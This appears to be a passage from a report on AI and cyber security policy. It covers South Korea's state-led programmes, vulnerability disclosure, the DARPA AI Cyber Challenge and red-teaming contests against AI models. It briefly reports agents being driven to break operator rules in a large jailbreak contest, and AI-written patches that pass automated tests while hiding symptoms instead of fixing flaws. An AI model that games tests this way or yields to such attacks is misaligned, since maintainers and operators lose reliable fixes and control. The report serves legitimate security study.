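| Singapore | Coordinating minister for national security, with the Cyber Security Agency | Binding on critical infrastructure, voluntary for foreign labs | Central monitoring and talks with labs |
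| Japan | Prime minister's AI headquarters and the National Cybersecurity Office | Voluntary for AI developers, binding on critical infrastructure | Official guidance, cooperation agreements and action against attackers' servers |

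## South Korea: a state-led ecosystem in detail

In South Korea, the government makes most of the decisions about AI security and then brings companies in. Ministries tell firms when to check their systems, pay suppliers to develop AI security products, and have chosen the team that will build a national security model. The subject became urgent in 2025 after hackers broke into the phone companies SK Telecom and KT and the online retailer Coupang, all of which held the state's security certificate. In October 2025 the interior ministry admitted that hackers had also broken into the government's own administrative network.

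### Who is in charge

The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for private networks. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's main spy agency, is responsible for government departments and public institutions, and the defence ministry looks after military systems. The National Security Office, part of the president's office, coordinates all three. A separate regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, covers personal data in the public and private sectors.

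국가인공지능전략위원회's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a roadmap from the presidential committee on AI strategy, shows that the science ministry and the privacy regulator have very different powers. The science ministry requires larger online companies to obtain a security certificate. It can prosecute a company that ignores an order to preserve evidence, but there is no penalty for the breach itself. The privacy regulator can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover if personal data leak. A lab that lost the weights of an AI model but no personal data would therefore seem to escape the largest fine.

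The NIS has more control over the bodies it supervises. It tests security and network equipment before public institutions install it, and rates government departments' cyber security every year. The ratings count towards the government's evaluation of each department's performance. The NIS also investigates who was behind attacks.

The committee mainly criticizes these checks for happening once a year, or once per purchase, and mostly following checklists. A company can pass in March and have a serious new flaw in April. According to 전자신문's opinion article *침해 '예방'의 가치, 제대로 매겨져 있는가* (2026), the government has since gained a stronger power through an amendment to the Network Act, the main law on online services, which lets officials start investigating a company without waiting for it to report a breach.

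The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) does most of the practical work for the science ministry. It receives incident reports, issues certificates, distributes grants and organises a hacking defence competition, ACDC. In February 2026 it set up a division for the AI security industry, another for preventing digital threats and a ransomware response team. KISA therefore promotes the security industry, certifies companies and helps investigate breaches at companies it has certified. If an investigation finds that a certified firm's controls were poor, that finding also casts doubt on KISA's certificate.

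The National Security Office's coordination has been fairly basic so far. Since August 2026 it has had the three ministries and agencies survey the systems and networks in their sectors, and it has held a mid-term check on their progress, according to SBS's *안보실, 민·관·군 사이버안보 공동대응 회의…IT자산 관리점검*. It also wants organisations to adopt software bills of materials sooner, which list every component in a program. Without such an inventory, nobody can quickly tell which systems a newly discovered flaw affects.

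### Where the money goes

KISA divided 12 billion won ($8.3 million) among 50 firms working on 18 projects in 2026, an average of 240 million won (about $166,000) per firm, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't launches $8.3 mil. AI cybersecurity program, selects 50 firms*. Firms can use the money to bring AI security products to market, grow as AI security companies, build integrated security systems or introduce "zero trust", in which a network continually checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside it. One group, led by the security firm Sands Lab, will build a platform that detects attacks and responds to them automatically.

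KISTI, a state research institute, has a larger and longer project, which will spend 47.2 billion won on automated defence by 2030. Its 12 partners from research and industry include the electronics institute ETRI and the university KAIST. 아시아투데이 (2026) lists the system's three parts as an AI "cyber twin", an AI hacker and an AI profiler. A cyber twin is normally a working copy of a real network, so the AI hacker could presumably attack the copy without endangering the original. The system is supposed to cover prevention, test attacks and the analysis of real incidents. Nobody could confirm the "zero hacking" promised in the project's title, because some intrusions go unnoticed.

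The government is providing chips instead of cash for the national security model. On 3 September the science ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest web portal, over one led by SK Telecom. The consortium gets 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months, but keeping them past the fifth month depends on an evaluation. Members include the universities KAIST, Seoul National, Korea and POSTECH, as well as power companies and the Financial Security Institute.

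The government supplies only a small part of the consortium's computing power. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud plans to use 4,000 of its own B200 chips and that LG will add 256 older H200 chips. The government's 256 chips would be about 6% of the total. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that the ministry puts the cost of renting chips for each team in a separate competition, for general AI models, at 40 billion won for six months. If that pays for about 1,000 chips per team, the government's 256 chips for the security consortium are worth roughly 17 billion won. The grant probably matters less for the computing power than for its conditions, such as the mid-term evaluation.

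All three programmes fund the development of new technology. Small firms, which file more than 80% of incident reports, have had less help. The number of small firms KISA supports fell by 68.6% in two years, according to figures from the legislator Han Jun-ho reported in *한준호 의원 "중소기업이 사이버 침해사고 80% 차지"* (방, 2026). The ministry's budget for small firms' security is 3 billion won, a quarter of what KISA gave to the 50 firms. The government has proposed raising it to 50 billion won in 2027, mainly to extend a security monitoring service.

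Better security products won't help firms that don't buy them. ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부, 일정 앞당겨 CVD 상반기 시범 실시* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials in April, the head of the security company SecureLink complained that the bosses of small firms rarely think about security and so seldom buy it. His company stands to gain if they buy more.

### The response to Mythos, April to June 2026

No Korean organisation was in Project Glasswing, the group that got early access to the model Mythos in April 2026. Members could use it to search their own software and open-source programs for flaws. Korean companies had to wait for the flaws to become public.

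The science ministry started with warnings. On 14 April it asked the security chiefs of about 30,000 companies to check how prepared they were, and on 30 April it sent out guidance with rules for chief executives. In May it met AI developers, security firms and academics, who, Digital Today reports, wanted South Korea to join the American companies' programmes and build up its own AI security capabilities.

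When Anthropic published its first Glasswing report, participants had found more than 16,000 vulnerabilities, but the Korean government could analyse only the 88 that were public. It found that two of them affected South Korea and issued a notice on 24 May, according to Lee, a reporter at Digital Today.

South Korea gained access to an American model two days later. The ministry and OpenAI met on 26 May to discuss the country's entry to the company's access programme for governments, and the ministry confirmed it the next day. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* says that South Korea and Japan joined together, after the United States and Canada. KISA runs the Korean side of the programme, which gives selected agencies OpenAI's security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A separate Korean plan extends some of the help to companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy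 chief, said in The Korea Herald's *OpenAI brings GPT-5.5-Cyber to Korea in security push* that the company wanted trusted defenders to get the tools "faster than bad actors".

On 29 May the ministry presented a plan for handling large numbers of newly found flaws:

- KISA's new vulnerability management centre collects information about flaws and patches from South Korea and abroad.
- It sends notices to about 28,000 company security chiefs, to industry information-sharing centres, and to government and military situation rooms.
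- The science ministry runs the main situation room, while other ministries run rooms for their own industries. The National Security Office coordinates the response if an attack begins.
- Ministries check that about 1,200 key companies and institutions, including large banks, energy firms, hospitals and private universities, have listed their systems and applied the patches.

The companies still have to install the patches themselves. Government checks cover about 1,200 organisations, so most of the 28,000 get only a notice. The plan also gives small firms a web tool for assessing their own security, and help identifying open-source components. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to check small firms' software using the American models it has access to.

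On 3 June the ministry said KISA had also joined Project Glasswing. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were among the companies joining, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. In seven weeks, South Korea had gone from issuing a general warning to having access to the two leading American security models.

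Most of these measures protect ordinary software from attackers who use AI. The plan includes less on protecting AI systems themselves, though it provides for an investigation committee to meet immediately when an incident involves an AI service.

### A legal route for well-meaning hackers

Finding a flaw in a live Korean website can be a crime even if the finder reports it straight away. Article 48 of the Network Act bans unauthorised access to networks and makes no exception for good intentions. A well-meaning hacker may also see personal data by accident, disrupt a service, or break copyright law by bypassing a technical protection.

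For years South Korea therefore had only a limited scheme, in which people could report flaws in products to KISA, but not flaws in live networks. The government paid the rewards, and companies had no duty to fix the flaws. According to the presidential committee's roadmap, KISA received 2,525 reports in 2025 and rewarded 781. It published only three flaws, down from 71 in 2020, so other users of the affected products had little chance to learn about the rest.

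The roadmap, dated 25 February 2026, proposes coordinated disclosure for products and live services. An organisation would publish a policy on which systems outsiders may test, what they must not do and how to report what they find. It would have to fix a flaw within a set time, for example 90 days, and then disclose it, although both the organisation and the hacker could remain anonymous. KISA would sort the reports for organisations too small to do so themselves.

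The committee wants to introduce this in three steps. Pilots in 2026 test the idea under existing law. In 2027, the science ministry and the NIS write guidelines for their sectors, and companies get incentives to join, such as preference in public contracts and lower fines after a data leak. Finally, parliament would change the law to protect hackers who follow the rules. Disclosure policies would gradually become compulsory for public bodies and strongly encouraged for companies.

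The roadmap's main precedent is a 2016 Pentagon exercise that invited hackers to test its public websites. In 24 days, 1,410 hackers submitted 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid. The exercise cost about $150,000, roughly half of it for rewards to the hackers. The US defence secretary said that an ordinary outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. That comparison slightly favours the exercise, because an audit also covers internal systems that the hackers could not touch.

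The Korean pilot ran on live services at eight public bodies and seven companies, including LG Uplus, Samsung Life Insurance and the games company Nexon. Hackers took ethics training, signed a pledge and agreed to terms for handling personal data. They could use AI tools. 머니투데이's *'민·관·국민' 삼각 공조로 보안구멍 막는다…국내 첫 보안취약점 신고조치제 시범운영* (2026) puts the prize fund at 20 million won, or about $14,000.

*화이트해커 698명이 기업·공공기관 보안 취약점 202건 찾아냈다* (이, 2026) reports the results, which the government announced on 23 November. The 698 hackers submitted 1,343 reports, of which 202 were real vulnerabilities, and the organisations fixed them. About 15% of the reports were valid, slightly more than the Pentagon's 12%. According to the government, the testing caused no outages, which had been one of the companies' main worries.

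These results are for ordinary cyber security. The 202 flaws had remained despite any checks the organisations already did, but, as at McKinsey, the number of breaches avoided is unknown. The 15 organisations volunteered, so they may be better than average at handling reports. A permanent system would have to work for organisations that are less willing or less well staffed.

The legal problem remains. In a government survey of 52 of the hackers, 81% wanted a permanent system that let them test within set rules without getting consent first, and participants worried about prosecution. The sample is small and includes only people who chose to take part, but hackers who stayed away because of the legal risk would probably worry about it more.

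Only South Korean nationals aged 19 or over could take part. In July the American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies responsible for this work published joint guidance. @IT's *脆弱性報告を受け付けない企業は危うい？* (2026) reports that the guidance advises against needless limits on nationality or age and calls for a clear promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A nationality rule is understandable when an intelligence agency first opens government systems to outsiders. If the rule becomes permanent, it will exclude most of the world's security researchers without stopping foreign attackers.

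The NIS spies abroad and will help manage reports of flaws, which raises a milder version of the worry about China's reporting rules. But its pilot covered public bodies' own services, and flaws in a Korean agency's website are of little use for spying on other countries. The plan to publish flaws once they are fixed is another safeguard.

### What has been delivered

Several of these measures exist only as plans or contracts, while others have produced results.

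| Measure | Announced | Reported by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability centre and joint situation room at KISA | May 2026 | Both exist |
| Access to restricted American models | May and June 2026 | KISA joined both programmes, but the US government later interrupted access to Mythos |
| Disclosure pilot | February 2026 | Complete, with 202 flaws fixed |
| Permanent disclosure system | February 2026 | Planned for 2027; hackers still face legal risk |
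| National security model | July 2026, for the end of the year | Ministry chose the team in September; use planned from 2027 |
| KISA's AI system for investigating breaches | Funding since 2025 | Still under development, with testing planned for 2027 |
| KISTI's automated defence project | 2026, to run until 2030 | Work has started |

A ministry official quoted in 류 (2026), *과기정통부 "AI가 찾는 취약점 급증…독자 보안 모델로 대응"*, said the vulnerability centre was in place by October. The official also said the main problem had moved from finding flaws to fixing them in time. The centre could send out notices quickly and still make little difference if companies are slow to install patches.

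KISA's clean-up service for home computers, an ordinary cyber security service, shows how large the gap between finding vulnerabilities and fixing them can be. Four antivirus products looked for outdated software and offered users a button to update or remove it, which is about as easy as patching gets. 오마이뉴스's *업데이트 놓친 PC 취약점, 백신이 찾았다... 555만 건 막아낸 '클리닝'* reports that the products flagged 12.31 million vulnerable programs over eight months, and that users dealt with 5.55 million of them, or 45%.

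Legislators have criticised the pace of KISA's system for investigating breaches. The system received 5 billion won in 2025 and 15 billion in 2026, and will get another 10 billion in 2027. It is not finished, but Choi Woo-hyuk, a senior ministry official, forecast at a parliamentary hearing on 15 October that it would cut the time an investigation takes to a third or less, according to 세계일보's *AI 해킹 확산에 정부 대응 강화…화이트해커 제도화 추진*.

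The timetable for the national model has already slipped. In July Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, promised the model by the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end* (2026). But the consortium's ten months of access to chips began in September and will run until the middle of 2027. An early version could appear sooner.

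### Security sovereignty and American models

Bae calls the government's aim "AI security sovereignty", meaning defences built on Korean technology and models. The argument is partly about control, since an American company or the American government could reverse both Kwon's offer of access and Anthropic's invitation.

SoylentNews (2026), reposting an article from The Register, reports that in June Washington told Anthropic to offer Mythos only to American citizens. Anthropic could not do that, so it blocked access for everyone. Washington later intervened again before allowing some allies limited access. By 20 June, less than three weeks after KISA had joined Glasswing, the Korean security industry was alarmed at losing access, which would not have happened with a Korean model.

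South Korea also has practical reasons to want a domestic model. Some Korean networks, such as those of power companies and defence firms, have little or no connection to the internet, so they can't easily use a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. The consortium plans a version for closed networks. Officials also have to consider what they reveal when they ask a foreign model to look for holes in Korean systems. In 경향신문's *정부, ‘사이버 보안’ 오픈AI 손 잡았다···오픈AI “한국서 AI는 공공재”*, Kwon responds that OpenAI can store the data in South Korea or, for some customers, not store it at all. That addresses data privacy, but not the risk that South Korea could lose access to the model.

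The main argument against a national model is that it may not be good enough. Attackers will use the best model they can get, and a defender limited to a weaker one will miss flaws that they find. Kim Seung-joo is a professor at Korea University, which belongs to the consortium. In 박 (2026), *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, he asks whether the government aims to use a Korean model or to build a security AI that can compete with the world's best. These aims may well conflict, since the best available starting point for a security model might not be Korean.

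The objection is much weaker if the Korean model supplements foreign models instead of replacing them. Choi told parliament that the government would use frontier models for urgent checks until its own was ready. Agencies could then use both, with the Korean model for closed networks and as a fallback. But in May the ministry spoke of moving the country's whole security system to independent AI technology from 2027. If that meant giving up better foreign tools, it would make South Korea less secure.

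South Korea would still depend partly on the US, because the consortium will train its models on more than 4,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company. The US could restrict sales of the next generation of chips, making the models harder to keep up to date. It could not easily switch off a finished model running on Korean computers, so having its own models protects South Korea better against a sudden loss of access than against falling behind.

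The consortium's plan to release its work as open source creates another problem. It is building two models of 700 billion parameters each, according to 세계일보's *네이버클라우드, ‘한국형 보안 AI모델’ 개발*. One, based on Naver's HyperCLOVA X, will specialise in defence, and the other, based on LG's EXAONE, in attack. An open release would help small security firms, which could build products on the models without a foreign company's permission. It would also give criminals the attack model, and the consortium could not take it back. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their security models for this reason, and the case for restricting the Korean attack model grows stronger as it becomes more capable.

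The consortium will test the models in seven industries, including energy, finance and semiconductors. It could answer Kim's question by also running the American models on the same systems and publishing how many real flaws each model found.

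## Contests: what they found and what was fixed afterwards

Some security contests ask teams to find or repair flaws in software, and others ask them to make an AI model break its rules. The best-measured contest is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the Pentagon agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Its organisers planted most of the flaws, so they knew how many of those the teams had missed. Teams used AI to defend ordinary software and did not attack AI models.

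### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

Teams had to build systems that would find vulnerabilities in open-source software and patch them without human help. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the finalists' code and the organisers' database. Eleven of its 23 authors work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, and six work at Kudu Dynamics, which helped to run the contest. They had better access than any outsider, but they were also judging their own work.

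The organisers copied real programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, and inserted flaws modelled on past ones. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the AI models would not recognise them from their training data. According to DARPA (2025), the altered code never went into the public versions. Teams could also score points for finding flaws that nobody had planted.

The final lasted about 143 hours, and no team could touch its system during that time. Each had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The systems could earn points for four kinds of submission:

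- a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program fail (up to 2 points)
- a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working (up to 6 points)
- a judgement on whether a warning from another security tool is genuine (up to 1 point)
- a bundle that links all the findings about one flaw (up to 7 points, or as many lost if any link is wrong)

Patches earned the most because they save the most work for maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that advised on the design, says it held monthly meetings where maintainers could comment on the plans.

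The organisers multiplied the points for proofs, patches and judgements by 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so their value fell steadily to half at the deadline. A patch worth 6 points, submitted three hours into a 12-hour task, therefore earned 6 × (0.5 + 9/24), or 5.25 points.

The organisers also multiplied a team's score on each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost only 6%. The organisers kept the penalty small to leave room for experiments, but a maintainer who had to read all the wrong submissions would probably want a heavier one.

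DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Each of the seven finalists received $2 million for getting through the semifinal, and the top three in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Teams had to agree to publish their systems as open source to accept a prize, so the public would get working tools.

### What the final measured

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Many early reports give 54 of 70 because DARPA first announced the wrong total and corrected it later. The corrected article still wrongly gives 68% as the share of *identified* flaws that the teams patched, which is actually 80%.

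In the semifinal, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Much of the improvement since then is probably real, but the AI models had also improved, the budgets were much larger, and the flaws and rules were different. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, which held back systems that were better at repairing than at finding. All these percentages pool the teams' results, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it.

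DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* show that this is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a judgement on someone else's warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, which at $152 each comes to about 2,360 successful submissions. That is far more than the number of flaws, so many submissions must have been about the same flaws.

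Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw. That overstates what one system would cost, because seven teams searched the same code, but it also leaves out the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems. DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a bounty pays for a new flaw in real software.

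### Why the winner won

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, the security firm Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to the stability of Team Atlanta's system. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and Team Atlanta's system kept scoring to the end. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase, and that of Theori, a US–Korean security firm, stopped after the fourth.

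Other teams each lost points because of a single bug in their own system. The system built by 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, but a fault in the way it submitted patches left the team sixth overall. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs for one flaw, ran out of computing resources and crashed.

The scores are a poor guide to which technique works best, because a missing score may mean only that the system was down. Zhang and colleagues think the results for Java programs are more informative, because nearly all of those tasks came out while most systems were still running. Theori scored highest on these tasks for finding flaws, and Team Atlanta scored highest for repairing them.

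Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of inaccurate submissions. It had 227 points before penalties and Trail of Bits had 220, but only 44% of Theori's submissions were accurate, and it lost 16.3 points in penalties. Finishing third instead of second cost the firm $1.5 million in prize money, though it still placed ahead of four other systems. Some of the inaccurate submissions were redundant patches, which the rules counted as errors even if they worked.

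To see how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried some standard tools on them. An ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program altered inputs until it fails, found 34 of the 63 flaws when they ran it only on the parts of the software that contained one. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly repaired 33 when given a proof of each flaw. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have come in the top three.

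The finalists' systems still found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer could not, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to language models. A fuzzer making random changes rarely produces a valid PDF with a particular structure inside it, but a model can read the code and work out what the file should look like. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. The evidence for AI is therefore stronger for checking new code than for searching a whole program for old flaws.

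### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

The organisers checked patches automatically. A patch had to stop every known proof of the flaw and pass the program's own tests. This works at the scale of a contest, but it can let a bad patch through.

Zhang and colleagues had two people review the patches from Claude Code and from a second, simpler agent. For 53 flaws, Claude Code had produced patches that passed the automatic checks, but for 20 of these the reviewers found no correct patch. For the second agent, they found no correct patch for 26 of 57 flaws. Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions. Other patches broke something else, such as one that gave an image the wrong colours along its edges.

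The 38% and 46% error rates are for the two comparison agents, which ran on an AI model from early 2025. Georgia Tech's news summary of the research gives them as the rate for AI-generated patches in general. Most of the finalists' systems did better than these agents. However, the official count of 43 patched flaws is based on automatic checks, so some of those patches may be wrong too.

Faulty patches remained a problem after the contest. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation describes a later review by a team working on one of the contest's successor tools. The team checked 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong although they had passed every automatic test. Choosing among patches from several systems reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

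Human review now costs more than running the AI agents. The AI models for the two comparison agents cost about $340 in total, while checking their patches took two person-weeks. Better models should produce fewer wrong patches, but a maintainer who can't tell which ones are wrong still has to read them all.

### What happened to the real flaws

Sources differ on how many real flaws the final uncovered. DARPA announced 18 at the time, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports 27 issues. Independent engineers reproduced all 27 before reporting any to the maintainers. Later checking probably explains most of the difference.

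Some reproducible issues were not security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, a tool for reading office documents, expect it to fail on some files and don't treat such failures as vulnerabilities. Many of the real finds in Java programs were failures of this kind, where the program ran out of memory or stopped. Maintainers had already fixed some of the other issues by the time the reports were ready, and an existing fuzzing service had found one before the contest. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 led to a fix.

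After the final, DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive, which interviewed DARPA's programme manager and two of the teams, reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. The government paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. This is a more realistic price than $152, since it covers real flaws and the work of dealing with maintainers. The outlet does not report how many of the flaws were fixed.

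The fullest record of fixes comes from FuzzingBrain, the team that finished fourth. It says it had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects by February 2026, and that maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36, or 58% of those reported. The team rated most of the flaws medium or high in severity and four critical.

Whether a flaw got fixed depended heavily on who received the report. The maintainers of CUPS, the printing system used on many computers, fixed all six of its flaws, but the maintainers of BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, had fixed none of its five. FuzzingBrain's public page nevertheless lists the type of each BlueZ flaw and often the affected component, which gives attackers a hint about where to look.

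| Stage | Flaws found | Patched or fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, planted | 22 of 59 | 15 patched | Carney |
| Final, planted | 54 of 63 | 43 patched | DARPA |
| Final, real | 25 | 12 patched | Zhang and colleagues |
| Bonus period to March 2026, real | 83 | No figure | Cybersecurity Dive |
| FuzzingBrain's own campaign, real | 62 | 36 fixed by maintainers | FuzzingBrain |
| Team Atlanta after the contest, real | 25 | 9 fixed by maintainers, 8 in progress | Woeste |

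"Patched" in the table means a contest system wrote a patch, while "fixed" means the maintainers repaired their software. The last three rows probably overlap, so adding them up would count some flaws twice.

### Turning contest systems into tools

Even after their code was published, many of the systems were of little use to outsiders because they depended on infrastructure that only the contest had. Diecks describes OSS-CRS, a framework that came out of the contest, which gives such systems a standard way to run on other computers and lets users cap spending on AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain and has accepted a third tool. Trail of Bits made a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop.

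DARPA held the contest mainly to help secure critical infrastructure, but operators have been slow to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his firm had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Some operators did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in a partnership with the US health department. Infrastructure operators may also benefit without doing anything, because their equipment often contains open-source components that the teams have helped to repair.

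The contest systems now compete with AI companies' models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and get reports of little value, whereas the contest systems are much cheaper to run. His firm built one of them, so he is not a neutral source. But the commercial models find many more flaws in total, as Project Glasswing participants showed within weeks of getting access to Mythos.

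### Korea's contests and the question of talent

South Korea's government holds contests mainly to develop skilled people. The science ministry's AI hacking defence contest, ACDC, was in its second year when the final took place on 1 December 2026. 박 (2026), in *해커 160명, AI로 공·방 실력 겨룬다…'독파모·보안 특파모' 투입*, reports that 260 teams with 1,040 members entered the qualifying round. Forty teams reached the final, twice as many as in 2025, and half of them were student teams. The finalists worked on four tasks at once for eight hours:

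- building an AI agent that finds and attacks weaknesses in a server without seeing its source code
- building an agent that repairs a program, keeps it running and then withstands the organisers' attacks
- attacking other teams' servers in real time while spotting attacks on their own
- writing a program that carries out missions based on the game Tetris, which change and get harder each round

All four are about using automation well, and the servers in them are ordinary software, so the contest mostly tests AI as a tool for attack and defence. However, the organisers also describe it as a test of defending AI systems.

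Dropper, a team from the Korean security company AhnLab, won the 2026 AI hacking defense contest and received 50 million won (about $35,000), according to 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*. The finalists used four Korean AI models. The contest gave these models a public trial, but it can't show whether they are as good as American ones, which critics of the national security model want to know.

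Codegate, an older Korean contest, let humans and AI compete on the same problems. 박 (2026), in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*, reports that 3,333 people from 88 countries entered the online qualifying round and that 20 teams reached the main final in July. The organisers had developed an AI contestant with KAIST. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that it came 18th in that division and takes this as a sign that AI still can't beat human strategy on complex problems. But this was one system in one contest, and its placing depended on its design and the model behind it, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest AI systems could do.

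Contests are good at identifying skilled people, because everyone faces the same problems under the same time limit, but they do not show that anyone improved by taking part. Dropper's members already worked for a large security firm, and people who enter hacking contests are keener than average, so if entrants often succeed in their later careers, that could be purely a selection effect.

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said at the awards that Korea needs both good models and experts who can use them. To find out whether ACDC helps to produce such experts, the ministry could follow the teams that narrowly qualified for the final and those that narrowly missed it. These teams should be similar in ability, so if more of the qualifiers were working in security three years later, the final probably made a difference. The coverage of the 2026 final mentions no follow-up of the 80 finalists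 from 2025.

Kim Taesoo's career suggests the most that contests can do for a researcher, although he was an established professor before the AI Cyber Challenge began. He led Team Atlanta, and 정, in *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*, notes that he is now a vice-president for security research at Microsoft and was due to give the keynote at Codegate.

### Contests that attack AI models

A public red-teaming contest invites people to make an AI model do something its developer has forbidden. Unlike the contests above, it tests the AI system itself.

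In April 2024, South Korea's science ministry invited about 1,000 people to a contest in Seoul to test language models from four Korean companies, Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru. Participants looked for problems such as false information, discrimination and leaks of personal data. The event involved the public and gave the developers examples to learn from, but it did not produce a public record of what the developers changed.

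Singapore's contest in late 2024 focused on cultural bias. Its media regulator brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries to test four models, and more than 300 people took part online. Participants got biased answers in both English and Asian languages, but most of the successful attempts were in Asian languages. This was useful to learn because developers mostly test their models in English. However, it is only partly a security finding, since a model can give a biased answer without being attacked.

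Britain's AI Security Institute supported a much larger contest, run by the security company Gray Swan in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their operators' rules, and more than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. An attacker can keep trying, however. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>). Researchers who analysed the contest found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and that larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to beat.

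The published results of the British contest include success rates but no count of fixes. Counting fixes would be difficult because after a developer retrains a model or adds a filter, someone has to attack it again to check whether the change worked. The organisers kept the successful attacks as a private test for later models. This comes closer to measuring improvement than a single contest can, but a model that resists the old attacks may still fail against new ones.

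### Can contests help attackers?

The main evidence for this worry comes from China. Until 2018, Chinese teams often won international contests in which hackers demonstrate unknown flaws in popular products. The authorities then discouraged them from travelling, and a domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, began in Chengdu. That November a researcher won $200,000 there for a way of taking over an iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported that US officials had concluded that someone used the technique before the fix to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

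Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, argued in 2024 that this was part of a wider system in which contests and bug bounties supply Chinese state hackers with vulnerabilities and recruits. Later that year he and Dakota Cary, writing for the Atlantic Council, described a Chinese university contest whose entrants had to promise to keep their task secret and to remove any backdoors they left behind. Benincasa and Cary suspected that the target was a real organisation but could not prove it.

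The iPhone case is strong evidence that a contest can arm attackers, though it is a single case. Much of the risk depends on who learns of a flaw first. At Pwn2Own, the best-known international contest, the organisers pass each flaw to the product's maker, which normally has 90 days to fix it. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws to the state. Contests like ACDC and Codegate avoid most of the problem because entrants attack systems that the organisers built. The AI Cyber Challenge found real flaws, which its organisers sent to the software's maintainers.

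Even a well-run contest produces skilled people and tools. ACDC rewards teams for building agents that attack, and some of its finalists came from the military. Governments around the world recruit from hacking contests, so it would be hard to object only when China does it. Secrecy and the use of illegal targets are better reasons to object.

DARPA's decision to publish the finalists' systems also carries a risk, since anyone can use them to look for flaws. Zhang and colleagues reply that the systems also repair software, and that defenders can use them first. That works less well for projects where reports wait for months than for those that fix flaws quickly, because an attacker needs only the part of the system that finds flaws. The published code probably adds little risk by now, since attackers can also use commercial models, and small software projects can afford few other tools.

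### What planted flaws and prize money can't show

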